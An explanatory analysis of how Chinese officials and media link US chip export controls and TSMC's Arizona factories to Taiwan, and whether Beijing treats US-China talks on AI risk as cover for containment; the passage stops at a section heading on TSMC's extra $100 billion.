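# How China links US chip controls and TSMC's move abroad to Taiwan, and what this does to talks on AI risk

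## The institutions, chips and talks behind the dispute

In October 2022 the United States imposed its first broad restrictions on China's access to advanced computer chips. Over the following years Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, built factories in Arizona. Chinese officials call the restrictions containment (遏制), meaning an effort to hold back China's development as a whole rather than limit specific security risks. They call the factories the hollowing out (掏空) of Taiwan, arguing that moving chip production abroad strips the island of its industrial base. Beijing claims Taiwan as Chinese territory, so this complaint is about sovereignty as well as industry.

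The same two governments also held official talks on the dangers of AI in Geneva in 2024 and revived them in 2026. Washington now calls them the Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue. If Beijing thinks that American policy on chips and Taiwan has a single purpose, it may suspect that the AI dialogue has that purpose too. Judging whether it does takes some knowledge of the chips, the law and the people who speak for China.

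### TSMC and the chips that AI needs

Nvidia and most other designers of AI chips own no chip factories. They send their designs to foundries, companies that make chips for other firms. TSMC held more than 70 percent of the foundry market in 2025 and makes more than 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2026), a Washington think tank. Stanford HAI, the university institute that produces the yearly AI Index, found that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

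Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer process. TSMC (2026) classes 7-nanometre and newer processes as advanced. In the second quarter of 2026, these processes brought in 77 percent of its revenue from wafers, the silicon discs that are cut into chips. 郑 (2026) reported in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the share rose to 79 percent the next quarter and that high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, brought in 68 percent of all revenue.

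Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks three inputs to an AI chip. The first is the logic die, which does the calculating and comes from TSMC's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. The second is high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the die. The third is CoWoS, the packaging process TSMC uses to join the die and memory on one base. Because a chip needs all three, a wafer factory alone does not make a country self-sufficient in AI chips.

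TSMC's first plant in Arizona has produced 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, and its second should start on 3-nanometre chips in 2027, according to the market researcher TrendForce. TSMC has only begun preparatory work on the site's first advanced packaging plant. Once it finishes the projects TrendForce describes, Arizona will have about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips.

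### How an American rule reaches a factory in Taiwan

An export control here means a US rule that requires a government licence to ship listed chips, chipmaking tools or computing services to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers these rules. On their own, they would not cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sells to a buyer in Shanghai, because the chip never passes through the United States.

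The foreign direct product rule extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Its several versions all apply two tests, one of the product and one of where it is going. In the version of December 2024 that covers chipmaking equipment, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) explained, a foreign-made item can meet the product test just by containing a chip, provided that the tool used to make the chip was a direct product of specified American technology. An item can meet the destination test if, for example, a firm on an American blacklist is party to the deal or the seller knows that the item is bound for China. An item that meets both tests needs an American licence, whatever the nationality of the factory. TSMC can hardly avoid the product test, because advanced chipmaking depends on American tools and software at so many points.

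American officials first used the foreign direct product rule against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. According to Nagpal's *Decoding the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR)*, sellers needed a licence if they knew that Huawei was a party to the transaction, even if only as a purchaser. The October 2022 package added versions of the rule for advanced computing and supercomputers, which are listed in *US Drops New Export Controls*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A year later BIS blacklisted 13 more Chinese chip developers. Any foundry making chips for them would need a licence before sending the chips, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

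All this depends on a foundry knowing who its customer is, and it may not. TSMC made chips that ended up with Huawei, and *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats that diversion as the weakness that led to a further rule in January 2025. In that rule, BIS (2025) set out extra checks for foundries and for the firms that package and test chips. So TSMC, a Taiwanese company, now screens its customers under American law, and would have to even if it had never built anything in Arizona.

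### Taiwan's status, and who speaks for Beijing

Beijing holds that there is one China, that Taiwan is part of it, and that the question is an internal affair for the Chinese people to settle. Zhu Fenglian, a spokesperson for the Taiwan Affairs Office (TAO), repeated this position on 14 January 2026 in a briefing translated by Taiwan Security Monitor, a project at George Mason University. Taiwan governs itself under the name Republic of China, with its own elections and army. President Lai Ching-te and the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) hold that neither the Republic of China nor the People's Republic is subordinate to the other, which Beijing calls separatism. Beijing makes official contact conditional on the "1992 Consensus", by which it means an understanding that both sides accept one China. Taipei's office for relations with the mainland replies that the Communist Party invented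 the term later.

Many Chinese offices and newspapers comment on these matters, but some carry far more authority than others. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) quotes Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of China, who judges a statement's authority by its issuer's place in the institutional hierarchy.

Statements by Xi Jinping, China's president and party leader, carry the most authority, whether they appear in speeches or in readouts, the summaries each government publishes of a diplomatic meeting. Each government chooses what to include in its own readout, and the two versions of a conversation often differ. Formal government statements rank next, followed by Foreign Ministry statements. A spokesperson's reply at a ministry briefing is also official, but it is the lowest level of official protest. The Foreign Ministry normally responds to US chip controls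 at this level. On 17 November 2026, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun called a new US chip rule economic coercion. His reply, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), mentioned neither Taiwan nor AI talks.

The Commerce Ministry can restrict exports as well as issue statements. On 6 January 2026 it announced controls on exports to Japan of dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods with military uses. Gong (2026) notes in *China's Use of Economic Punishment* that observers widely took this as punishment for the Japanese prime minister's remarks about a war over Taiwan. Because such a measure also hurts China, it is better evidence of what Beijing cares about than strong language in official statements.

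Among the media, only People's Daily editorials and articles by the paper's own "commentator" represent the views of the party's Central Committee. The authority of the paper's pieces by "Zhong Sheng", a pen name that sounds like "voice of China", is less clear. Michael Swaine, a specialist on Chinese foreign policy, first classed them as quasi-authoritative and later downgraded them to the upper tier of non-authoritative comment. Xinhua, the state news agency, is a good source for what officials said, but its own commentaries are not binding unless it labels them as authorised.

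Foreign reporters quote Global Times more than its rank deserves. It belongs to People's Daily but has to make money, and Miller says nothing in it is authoritative "in any meaningful sense". Still, there are reasons not to ignore it altogether. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Providing "Chicken Soup for the Soul"* argues that the propaganda system has used the paper to send deliberately vague signals, and the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that such outlets reveal nationalist pressure that the government has chosen to allow.

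Scholars at universities and state-linked institutes are the most interesting sources to read, but their importance is the hardest to judge. Miller writes in *Valedictory* that public media announce the party's line once leaders have decided, while the arguments beforehand appear in restricted publications. Since the 1990s, foreign-policy specialists have also disagreed with one another in public. Miller suggests that their articles may, like American op-eds, have no political importance until a leader takes them up.

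Even a message repeated in every tier of Chinese sources may not predict what China does. In *Occidental Fall*, Czin and Matthias compared official, semi-official and unofficial Chinese writing on American decline and found that surges in the rhetoric did not closely match shifts in foreign policy. They also found that sources at the top of the hierarchy were more restrained than those in the middle. State media wrote of America's "hegemonic decay", while Foreign Minister Wang Yi, discussing export controls, spoke of "hegemonic bullying".

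The charge of hollowing out comes mainly from the TAO, the office of China's State Council (its cabinet) that speaks on Taiwan. The TAO usually comments on TSMC in response to reporters' questions at regular press briefings, and it publishes the questions with the answers. On 21 January 2026 a reporter asked about Lai's meeting with a delegation from Arizona, at which Lai had expressed hope for a tax agreement to help firms such as TSMC settle in the United States. The spokesperson Peng Qing'en replied that Americans saw Taiwan as a "pawn" for "using Taiwan to contain China" (以台制华) and as an "ATM" for bringing manufacturing home. On 8 July a reporter asked about worries in Taiwan that TSMC was turning into "USMC". The spokesperson Chen Binhua said that the DPP had offered TSMC's investment to Washington as a "token of allegiance", according to Global Times' *Taiwan island's DPP authorities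 assists US in seizing the island's competitive industries* (2026).

Answers like these are good evidence that a phrase is approved language, and a phrase that several spokespeople repeat over months is probably a settled line. They are poor evidence that the topic is a priority, because it came up in a question and an outsider cannot tell how the office chose which questions to take. They also cannot establish that leaders made any decision for the reasons given. Peng and Chen both spent much of their answers on the DPP, presumably hoping to unsettle its voters, and neither was addressing American negotiators on AI.

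### The cover claim

The suspicion about the AI dialogue, the cover claim for short, is that Beijing sees US offers of AI risk talks as cover for a strategy to hold back China's technology and keep Taiwan apart from it. The reasoning it attributes to Beijing has four steps:

1. US chip controls are containment.
2. TSMC's move to the United States serves the same policy.
3. Taiwan is an instrument of that policy.
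4. Therefore Beijing cannot take American talks on AI risk at face value.

Chinese leaders can base policy on a step they believe, even if it is false.

The charge of containment would be stronger if the controls covered ordinary commercial technology, or if American officials named China's economic growth as the target. It would be weaker if the lists were narrow and tied to weapons or surveillance, or if Washington were ready to license everything else. American analysts sometimes describe the controls in terms close to Beijing's. CSIS wrote that two rules of January 2025 worked together by "systematically closing off China's access to advanced computing", though Washington dropped one of them, the AI Diffusion Rule, within months. Still, the charge of containment concerns China's development as a whole, and advanced computing is only part of that.

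The cost of producing in America lends some support to Beijing's account of TSMC's move. Peng cited reports that labour at the American plants costs more than twice as much as in Taiwan and that their gross margin is an eighth of the Taiwanese figure. 郑 reported that TSMC's executives said in October 2026 that production abroad remains expensive and will dilute margins for years. A company that builds where it earns less may be doing so under pressure, but it may also be following its customers, which is the reason TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, gave for a further $100 billion of American investment in July, according to Fortune (2026). TSMC also plans to build 13 new plants in Taiwan over the coming years and five or six in the rest of the world, which does not look like a departure from Taiwan. Even proof that Washington pushed TSMC to Arizona would not settle the dispute, since a government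 might want chip factories at home simply because a war or blockade could cut off the ones in Taiwan.

The claim that Taiwan is an American instrument would be supported by decisions that Taipei took at American direction and against its own interest. Refusals, hard bargaining or controls that Taipei adopted for its own security would suggest otherwise. TSMC's compliance with the foreign direct product rule is weak evidence for the claim, because the rule equally binds a South Korean foundry that uses American tools. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) describes cooperation as a gain for Taiwan because it could reinforce the "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips gives other countries a reason to protect the island.

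The charge that Taiwan is being used as an instrument is also loose enough to be hard to refute. On 14 January 2026 Zhu warned that the DPP would end up as "discarded pawns" of outside powers, and a week later Peng called Taiwan a pawn for containing China. A pawn can be used or given up, so the charge fits both American commitment to Taiwan and American indifference. Czin and Matthias noticed the same habit in Chinese writing on American decline, which treats both US activism abroad and US withdrawal as symptoms.

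The last step does not follow from the other three. Washington and Moscow negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while the United States openly pursued containment of the Soviet Union, and neither had to trust the other's motives to find the talks useful. The claim that the AI dialogue is a cover therefore needs separate evidence. The strongest would be a Chinese official calling it one. Nearly as strong would be a refusal to meet that cited chip controls or Taiwan, or a demand for concessions on either as a condition for talks. Continued meetings after new controls would be evidence against the claim, especially if Beijing sent people with technical knowledge and authority. A Chinese scholar who voices the suspicion shows that it circulates and that the censors permit it. An American who describes what Beijing thinks is offering an interpretation, however well informed.

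China's top leadership has given one hint of a link between chip controls and Taiwan. Xi gave President Biden four red lines when they met in Lima in November 2024, according to China's readout. They were Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and China's right to development. In *China's Red Line Inflation Problem*, the economist Roach interprets the right to development as a rejection of American efforts to contain China. If that is right, Xi rejected containment and claimed Taiwan in the same conversation, but as separate items.

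### Timeline of the cases

- October 2022: Washington imposes its first broad controls on chips and chipmaking tools for China.
- December 2022: TSMC announces a second plant in Arizona.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials meet in Geneva for talks on AI risk.
- Late 2024: TSMC's first Arizona plant begins volume production.
- March 2025: TSMC raises its planned investment in the United States to $165 billion.
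- June 2025: Taiwan adds Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, to its own export control list.
- January 2026: The United States and Taiwan reach a trade agreement that covers chip investment.
- May 2026: Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Beijing, with Nvidia's H200 AI chips on offer to Chinese buyers.
- July 2026: TSMC adds $100 billion to its American plans.
- 16 November 2026: The Commerce Department issues a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips.
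- November 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

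## The October 2022 chip controls and China's charge of containment

Until October 2022, the toughest American chip rule applied to one Chinese company, Huawei. On 15 May 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foundries outside the United States made for Huawei with American software or technology. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Expands Export Restrictions on Huawei, Extends Temporary General License* (2020) identified foreign foundries with orders from Huawei or HiSilicon, its chip-design subsidiary, as the likely losers. TSMC was the most important of these foundries. According to Android Central's *Huawei faces new hurdle as TSMC cuts off chip orders*, foundries could deliver chips already in production until 14 September but needed a licence for everything else.

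Within days the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that TSMC had stopped taking new orders from Huawei. TSMC called this "purely market rumour", according to Reuters' *Taiwan chip maker TSMC stops new Huawei orders after US restrictions*, but it stopped supplying Huawei when the grace period ended. Silicon Republic's *TSMC cuts off chip orders from Huawei due to new US restrictions* noted that on the day the rule came out, TSMC had confirmed its plan for a $12 billion plant in Arizona. People in Beijing might understandably suspect a bargain, though the shared date does not prove one.

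The Huawei rule required TSMC to screen orders by customer, so a Chinese company that was not on the American blacklist could still order a chip as powerful as any of Huawei's. From October 2022, TSMC also had to screen orders by the chip's capabilities.

### What the rules restricted

BIS issued the new rules on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, the tools for making them, and help from Americans.

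A chip needed a licence for export to China if it met both of two thresholds. Its computing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of each operation, had to reach 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Companies train large AI models on thousands of processors working together, so the thresholds covered the chips best suited to that job but not ordinary phone and laptop processors. The rules also restricted chips for large supercomputers. Tom's Hardware's *China Opposes Stiff U.S. Chip Export Sanctions With the WTO* gives the limit as 100 petaflops, or 100 thousand trillion high-precision calculations per second, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet.

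The restrictions on tools depended on what a Chinese factory made. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), suppliers needed a licence to equip a factory that made any of the following:

- logic chips with advanced transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
- DRAM, the working memory of a computer, at 18 nanometres or less
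- NAND flash, which stores data, with 128 layers or more

BIS would presume that licences for Chinese-owned factories should be denied, and would decide case by case for factories in China owned by multinationals. Americans also needed a licence to support production at these plants, a restriction that took effect five days after the rules were announced.

Together the rules blocked several ways for a Chinese AI company to replace the Nvidia chips it could no longer buy. The company might design its own chips and send the designs to TSMC, but the foreign direct product rule stopped that. Tom's Hardware names Biren, a Chinese designer, among the companies affected. If the company turned to a Chinese foundry instead, the foundry would have trouble getting the tools, or the American engineers to maintain them. China couldn't easily make the tools itself, because the rules also restricted supplies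 for building chipmaking equipment.

### Beijing's replies

Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied the next day that Washington wanted to keep its "sci-tech hegemony" and was abusing export controls to block and suppress Chinese companies, The Independent reported.

On 10 October the Commerce Ministry gave a longer and rather milder reply. *China harshly rebukes US' chip export controls* (Liu, 2022) reported that an official first welcomed Washington's removal of nine Chinese entities from its "unverified list", which imposes extra checks on exports to companies that BIS has been unable to vet. The official said this proved that cooperation could produce solutions, then objected to the 31 new names on the list and to the chip rules, saying the rules would hurt American exporters too. The China Semiconductor Industry Association's *中国半导体行业协会对美国商务部两项新的出口管制规定的声明* (2022) was milder still.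 It called the rules arbitrary and discriminatory, and asked Washington to return to the industry's existing forums for trade consultation.

All of these are complaints about trade. State media had already gone further. In *US' new chip export curbs seen as tech hegemony*, published in China Daily on 10 October, Ma (2022) described the rules as part of a "systematic push to contain China's rise in technology". By the end of the month China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was also using the word. He told US Secretary of State Antony Blinken by phone that Washington should stop "suppressing and containing China", and immediately added that it must correct its new export rules, though his stated objection was still that they violated free trade rules (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Speaks with U.S. Secretary of State Antony Blinken*, 2022).

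Xi took up the theme with President Biden in Bali on 14 November. He said that "suppression and containment" would only strengthen the will of the Chinese people, and he criticised anyone who would start a technology war, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022). In March 2023, looking back over the previous five years, he told business delegates to China's top political advisory body more bluntly that Western countries led by the United States had pursued all-round containment, encirclement and suppression of China, and that this had brought unprecedented challenges to the country's development.

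Xi's remarks carry the most authority but are the least specific, since he did not name the October rules on either occasion. They show that he saw American policy as containment. He presumably counted the chip controls as part of it, but it was Wang Yi who made the connection explicit.

Meanwhile, China's Commerce Ministry filed a legal complaint against the controls at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022 and called them "a typical practice of trade protectionism" (Orange Wang, *China files WTO suit against US over chip export controls*). Under WTO procedure, Washington had ten days to reply and 30 to begin consultations (Kanth, 2022, *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act*). If consultations failed, China could ask for a panel of judges.

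China's WTO complaint had little chance of bringing a remedy. Pagán (2023), the American ambassador to the WTO, maintained that its dispute system can neither review nor resolve questions of national security. A WTO panel had just rejected Washington's security defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs, but Kanth noted that Washington dismissed the ruling and kept the tariffs. American opposition had also left the WTO without a working appeals court. Presumably Beijing wanted to put the complaint on record and to appear as the defender of trade rules that other countries also relied on.

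### Three recurring charges

At the Foreign Ministry's briefing on 14 October 2022, spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security and abusing export controls (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 14, 2022*, 2022). Chinese officials have repeated both charges since, often with a third, "long-arm jurisdiction". In October 2025, all three appeared in one sentence of *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*, from China's Ministry of Commerce.

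Overstretching national security (泛化国家安全) means treating ordinary commerce as a security threat. China's charge that the US does this is hard to settle for AI chips, because the same chip can run a shopping site or a weapons simulation.

When China accuses the US of abusing export controls (滥用出口管制), it means that the US is using a tool meant to stop dangerous goods to hobble competitors. Chinese diplomats put this charge partly in legal terms at a WTO meeting in November 2022. They argued that the American controls had no basis in any multilateral export control regime and that Washington was pressing other countries to copy them, Kanth reported. Washington did act first and look for partners afterwards. By early 2023, Japan and the Netherlands had agreed in principle to tighten their own controls, according to The Edge Malaysia.

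Long-arm jurisdiction (长臂管辖) means applying American law to what foreign companies do outside the United States. The term accurately describes how the foreign direct product rule applies to TSMC. Beijing's objection in principle is weaker, because in October 2025 it announced its own controls on goods that foreign companies make abroad with Chinese rare earths, though it suspended them the following month.

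By the autumn of 2026 Chinese officials were using the same language about software. On 20 October the Commerce Ministry objected to an American order that civilian federal agencies stop using Chinese AI products. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), the ministry again accused Washington of overstretching national security, and this time of abusing "administrative means" rather than "export controls". A government can defend its choice of software for its own offices on security grounds much more easily than a ban on a Taiwanese foundry's sales to Shanghai. The ministry used nearly the same words for both, which suggests that its wording is a poor guide to how seriously it takes a particular measure.

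The October 2026 statement also bears directly on the cover claim. In it, the ministry asked Washington to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, which would be an odd request if the ministry regarded the dialogue as part of the suppression it had just condemned. However, a spokesperson might make such a request only to make Washington look at fault.

Some Chinese scholars connect the charges with a loss of trust. People's Daily Online (2026) interviewed several in June, after the US and Chinese presidents agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Li Yan, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, said some Americans overstretch national security to justify containment and rally allies against China. Zhang Linghan, of China University of Political Science and Law, said the abuse of security had severely undermined mutual trust in technology cooperation.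 But Li also called for deeper exchanges on AI, and none of the scholars quoted described the dialogue as a trick.

### The argument that the controls are containment

Chinese officials usually assert containment rather than argue for it. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Washington has given up keeping a limited lead in chips and now wants the largest lead it can get.
2. Export controls can widen that lead only by slowing China down.
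3. Advanced chips are an input to the whole economy as well as to weapons.
4. Slowing China's progress in chips therefore slows its development as a whole, and Washington intends this.

The best evidence for China's charge comes from a US official. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), delivered at a technology conference three weeks before the rules came out, Sullivan said the old "sliding scale" policy of staying a couple of generations ahead no longer suited the times. He said of advanced logic and memory chips that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He added that the export controls on Russia had shown that such measures could be a "strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries.

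BIS also quoted the line when it briefed the public on the rules on 13 October, according to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022). *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022), by Covington, another American law firm, called the rules a "new approach to technology containment", which is close to Beijing's wording. The Chinese state broadcaster's international channel published an opinion piece by Lamb (2022) that discussed Sullivan's speech together with the new US National Security Strategy. Reporters also asked Mao about the strategy's aim of an "enduring competitive edge" over China, and she replied that the United States was clinging to a zero-sum Cold War mentality, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 13,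 2022* (2022).

Sullivan's speech is fairly good evidence that the policy changed. It also supports the claim about the wider economy, since he described advances in computing as new sources of economic growth before he mentioned their military uses. The claim that export controls work by slowing the other side is hard to dispute, because denying China a tool does not improve an American factory. Sullivan had other policies for improving American industry, including $52 billion for chip manufacturing and research in the United States.

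The last step of this argument is its weak point. In his speech, Sullivan spoke of a "select few" technologies and did not give lower Chinese growth as an aim. A government can expect a policy to slow a rival's growth without adopting it for that reason. The amount of growth at stake also matters, because China can develop in many ways without 14-nanometre factories, though perhaps not into the kind of technological power its leaders want.

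### The American reply, and what the rules support

American officials replied that the controls were narrow and aimed at military uses. BIS called them "targeted" and said China used the restricted chips and supercomputers to produce advanced weapons, plan military operations and abuse human rights. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, said its purpose was to keep sensitive technology from China's military, intelligence and security services. Sullivan answered Beijing directly in an April 2023 speech, saying the controls were tailored measures on a narrow slice of technology, not a "technology blockade".

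One objection to the rules is that they did not single out military buyers. A Chinese hospital needed a licence for a restricted chip just as a weapons laboratory did. The United States answers by pointing to military-civil fusion, China's strategy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* gives this strategy as one of the grounds for the rules. If a civilian buyer may pass a chip to the army, a promise of civilian use gives little assurance. The bureau also complained that host governments were delaying its inspections of buyers. On this reasoning, an exporter can reliably check only the chip's power.

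That is a good argument for controlling the most powerful AI chips, but it is less convincing for the limits on factories. NAND flash and DRAM have military uses, but they also go into ordinary phones and laptops. A presumption of denial for any Chinese-owned factory making advanced versions of them looks more like an attempt to hold back an industry, and so does the restriction on supplies for Chinese toolmakers. When Thea Kendler, a BIS official, explained the rules, she also mentioned China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. She connected it with surveillance and the military, but leadership in AI is also a commercial ambition.

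Other parts of the record favour Washington's account. The rules did not restrict older chipmaking, and a temporary licence let companies continue some manufacturing in China for customers elsewhere. Washington strengthened the controls in October 2023, as Xinhua's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023) reported, but by 2026 it was willing to license Nvidia's H200 chips for Chinese buyers, which is hard to reconcile with seeking the largest possible lead.

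Both governments therefore overstate their case. The controls were meant to hold back China's advanced chip industry and its AI computing, including the civilian parts, so they were broader than Washington's description of them as "narrow and military". But an effort to stop China's development as a whole would also have covered the older chips used in cars and household appliances. Beijing's charge of containment is about half right, since it holds for advanced chips and AI computing, the technology that the AI dialogue is about.

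### Taiwan in the early responses

Beijing did not make Taiwan part of its complaint at the start, although the October rules depended on TSMC's compliance. Taiwan is absent from the Commerce Ministry's statement of 10 October as China Daily reported it, from the transcript of Mao's briefing on 14 October and from the Chinese account of Wang Yi's call on 31 October. The Foreign Ministry was not avoiding the subject, since Xinhua's *One-China principle anchor of stability across Taiwan Straits* (2022) shows Mao discussing Taiwan on 10 October as a matter of reunification and separatism.

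In Bali, Xi raised Taiwan and the technology war with Biden, but separately. China's readout covers Taiwan first, calling it the "first red line" in the relationship, then democracy and political systems, and then containment and the technology war. In the passage on Taiwan, Xi reminds Biden of his assurance that the United States would not use Taiwan as a tool to contain China, the idea that would later connect the two subjects. But that passage does not mention TSMC or chips, and the assurance could just as well have been about arms sales or official visits.

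Taiwan, which belongs to the WTO as a separate customs territory, asked to join the consultations on China's complaint, and Washington agreed. Taiwan told the organisation that it made 61 percent of the world's chips below 16 nanometres, according to Taiwan News. It added that it did not intend to support China's complaint and was not expressing dissatisfaction with the American measures, The Edge Malaysia reported.

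Beijing's legal argument was awkward to apply to Taiwan. In November Chinese diplomats had told the WTO that the foreign direct product rule infringed the "sovereign rights" of other members. TSMC was the most important foundry under that rule, but Beijing could hardly defend Taiwan's sovereign rights while claiming the island as part of China. It may have been thinking of South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Either way, it had good reason to leave Taiwan out of an argument about trade law.

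Wang Yi came closest to linking the chip controls and Taiwan in another call with Blinken, on 23 December 2022. He demanded that Washington stop containing China's development and stop using "salami tactics" against China's red line, according to China Daily's *Wang Yi Has a Phone Call with US Secretary of State* (2022). He almost certainly meant Taiwan, since Xi had called it the first red line a month earlier and Blinken's reply reaffirmed the one-China policy. Wang also objected that Washington was seeking talks while "containing and stabbing China in the back". This is the cover claim in a general form, nearly a year and a half before the two governments held any talks on AI. Yet in the same call Wang asked for more dialogue "at all levels and in various fields".

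## TSMC's Arizona factories and the charge of hollowing out Taiwan, 2022–2025

On 6 December 2022, two months after the chip controls, President Biden went to Phoenix to see the first equipment go into TSMC's Arizona factory. The same day, TSMC (2022) announced that it had started building a second factory there, for 3-nanometre chips, and that the two would cost about $40 billion, up from the $12 billion it had first planned to spend. Biden said that American manufacturing was back. Morris Chang, who founded TSMC, told the guests that globalisation and free trade were "almost dead".

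Beijing had protested about chips for those two months without mentioning Taiwan, and at first it did not protest about TSMC's Arizona factory either. Che noted this silence in *Chinese newspaper vents anger at TSMC over new Arizona fab*, an article for the South China Morning Post (SCMP), a Hong Kong newspaper. The complaint that TSMC's move was hollowing out Taiwan came first from social media accounts, then from state and party newspapers. By 2025 China's Taiwan Affairs Office (TAO) was repeating it regularly.

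### Rumours before the ceremony

*China-origin disinformation campaign stoke Taiwan fears over microchips* (Robbins, 2023) describes research by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group. The group found about 2,900 items of "suspicious information" from Chinese actors or accounts, beginning in December 2021. Many were about TSMC. By April 2022, some messages said the United States was hollowing out the company and would start moving it to America as soon as the political risk near Taiwan rose. Before Taiwan's local elections that November, others said the DPP was selling TSMC to the Americans.

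One rumour of this kind spread on a messaging app on 3 November. It said that the DPP had sold TSMC, that China Airlines had eight large jets ready to carry off engineers and their families, and that Taiwan's government was paying for it all. TSMC told Taiwan FactCheck Center (2022) that it was paying the costs itself. Experts consulted by the centre said that TSMC had chosen Arizona at the US government's request and that Taiwan's government had nothing to do with it, so the correction cleared the DPP partly by attributing the move to Washington.

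A reader sent another image, dated the day after the Phoenix ceremony, to Cofacts, a Taiwanese site where volunteers check messages. It contrasted the statesmen who had built the "sacred mountain that protects the nation", as Taiwanese call TSMC, with Biden, President Tsai Ing-wen and her premier, whom it accused of hollowing it out together. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, answered the charge in a lecture with "no way". An image like this would look much the same whether it started in Beijing or in a Taiwanese family's chat group.

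### What the newspapers said in December 2022

Global Times' *Alarm is sounded after TSMC becomes 'USSMC'* (2022), an editorial published on 9 December, accused Washington of using pressure, subsidies and inducements to force a company from "our Taiwan region" to move. It said Washington's aim was to contain China's chip industry. It called the DPP "even more shameful" than the Americans for helping with the "hollowing out" of Taiwan and squandering the island's wealth as "proof of allegiance".

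Two days later, China Daily's *US damaging chip industry by hijacking it* (2022) explicitly linked TSMC's move to the October controls. After describing the controls, the editorial called the relocation of TSMC "another move" to turn technology into a weapon for containing China. It also said the relocation served an American strategy of using Taiwan as leverage against the mainland. The editorial contains nearly all the reasoning behind the cover claim, except the part about the AI talks, but neither newspaper's editorials commit the leadership to anything.

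Both editorials quoted Chang's gloomy remark about free trade, and Global Times recalled his earlier view that making more chips in America would be an expensive exercise in futility. But in March 2023 Chang said that the United States had begun its industrial policy on chips "to slow down China's progress", and that he supported it. Robbins takes this as an answer to the propaganda. It shows that Chang sided with the United States, but also that TSMC's founder agreed with Beijing about the purpose of American chip policy.

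### The Taiwan Affairs Office takes up the charge

In March 2024 a reporter asked the TAO about an article by three Taiwanese experts, including Burn Lin, a former TSMC vice-president. They argued that the CHIPS Act, the American law that subsidises chip factories, was badly designed and would hurt TSMC. They pointed to TSMC's plant in Camas, Washington, where costs were 50 percent higher than in Taiwan, and warned that such a burden might allow a rival to overtake the company.

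According to CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, TAO spokesperson Chen Binhua replied that the article reflected worries about the island's dominant industry "being hollowed out". He blamed the DPP for pandering to outsiders, although in CGTN's summary the article criticises the American law and does not mention the DPP. Chen also asked what Taiwan could rely on if it lost its "economic independence in industrial development".

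Beijing raised the charge again after reports that Washington had asked TSMC to move its advanced processes to the United States. On 11 December 2024 another spokesperson, Zhu Fenglian, said that TSMC had become the DPP's "pledge of allegiance", according to Global Times' *Mainland spokesperson warns of harm to Taiwan's industries* (2024). She cited opinion on the island that TSMC would sooner or later turn into an "American Semiconductor Manufacturing Company", and said the Americans would abandon Taiwan once they had fully used it as a pawn. A month earlier, Taiwan's economy minister had told local media that TSMC would make 2-nanometre chips in America but keep its most critical technology in Taiwan.

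By February 2025 Donald Trump was back in office, accusing Taiwan of taking America's chip business and threatening tariffs on its chips. American media reported that TSMC was in talks to take a stake in Intel, the struggling American chipmaker, but neither company confirmed this. On 26 February Zhu said that the DPP was giving Taiwan's chip companies away "as souvenirs" in return for support for independence, and that people in Taiwan feared TSMC would become "United States Semiconductor Manufacturing Co". There was plenty of evidence of this fear, although The Edge Malaysia's *China says Taiwan seeks to give away chip industry to US* (2025), a Reuters report, noted that Zhu offered none.

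Taipei replied that it would work with the industry to keep Taiwan's lead. Its economy minister also reminded reporters that TSMC needed government permission for any joint venture abroad, according to Lim (2025), in *Beijing accuses Taiwan of giving away chip companies like TSMC as 'souvenirs'*. The minister probably meant to reassure people, but the requirement also meant that Taipei would share responsibility for any deal it approved.

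### The extra $100 billion

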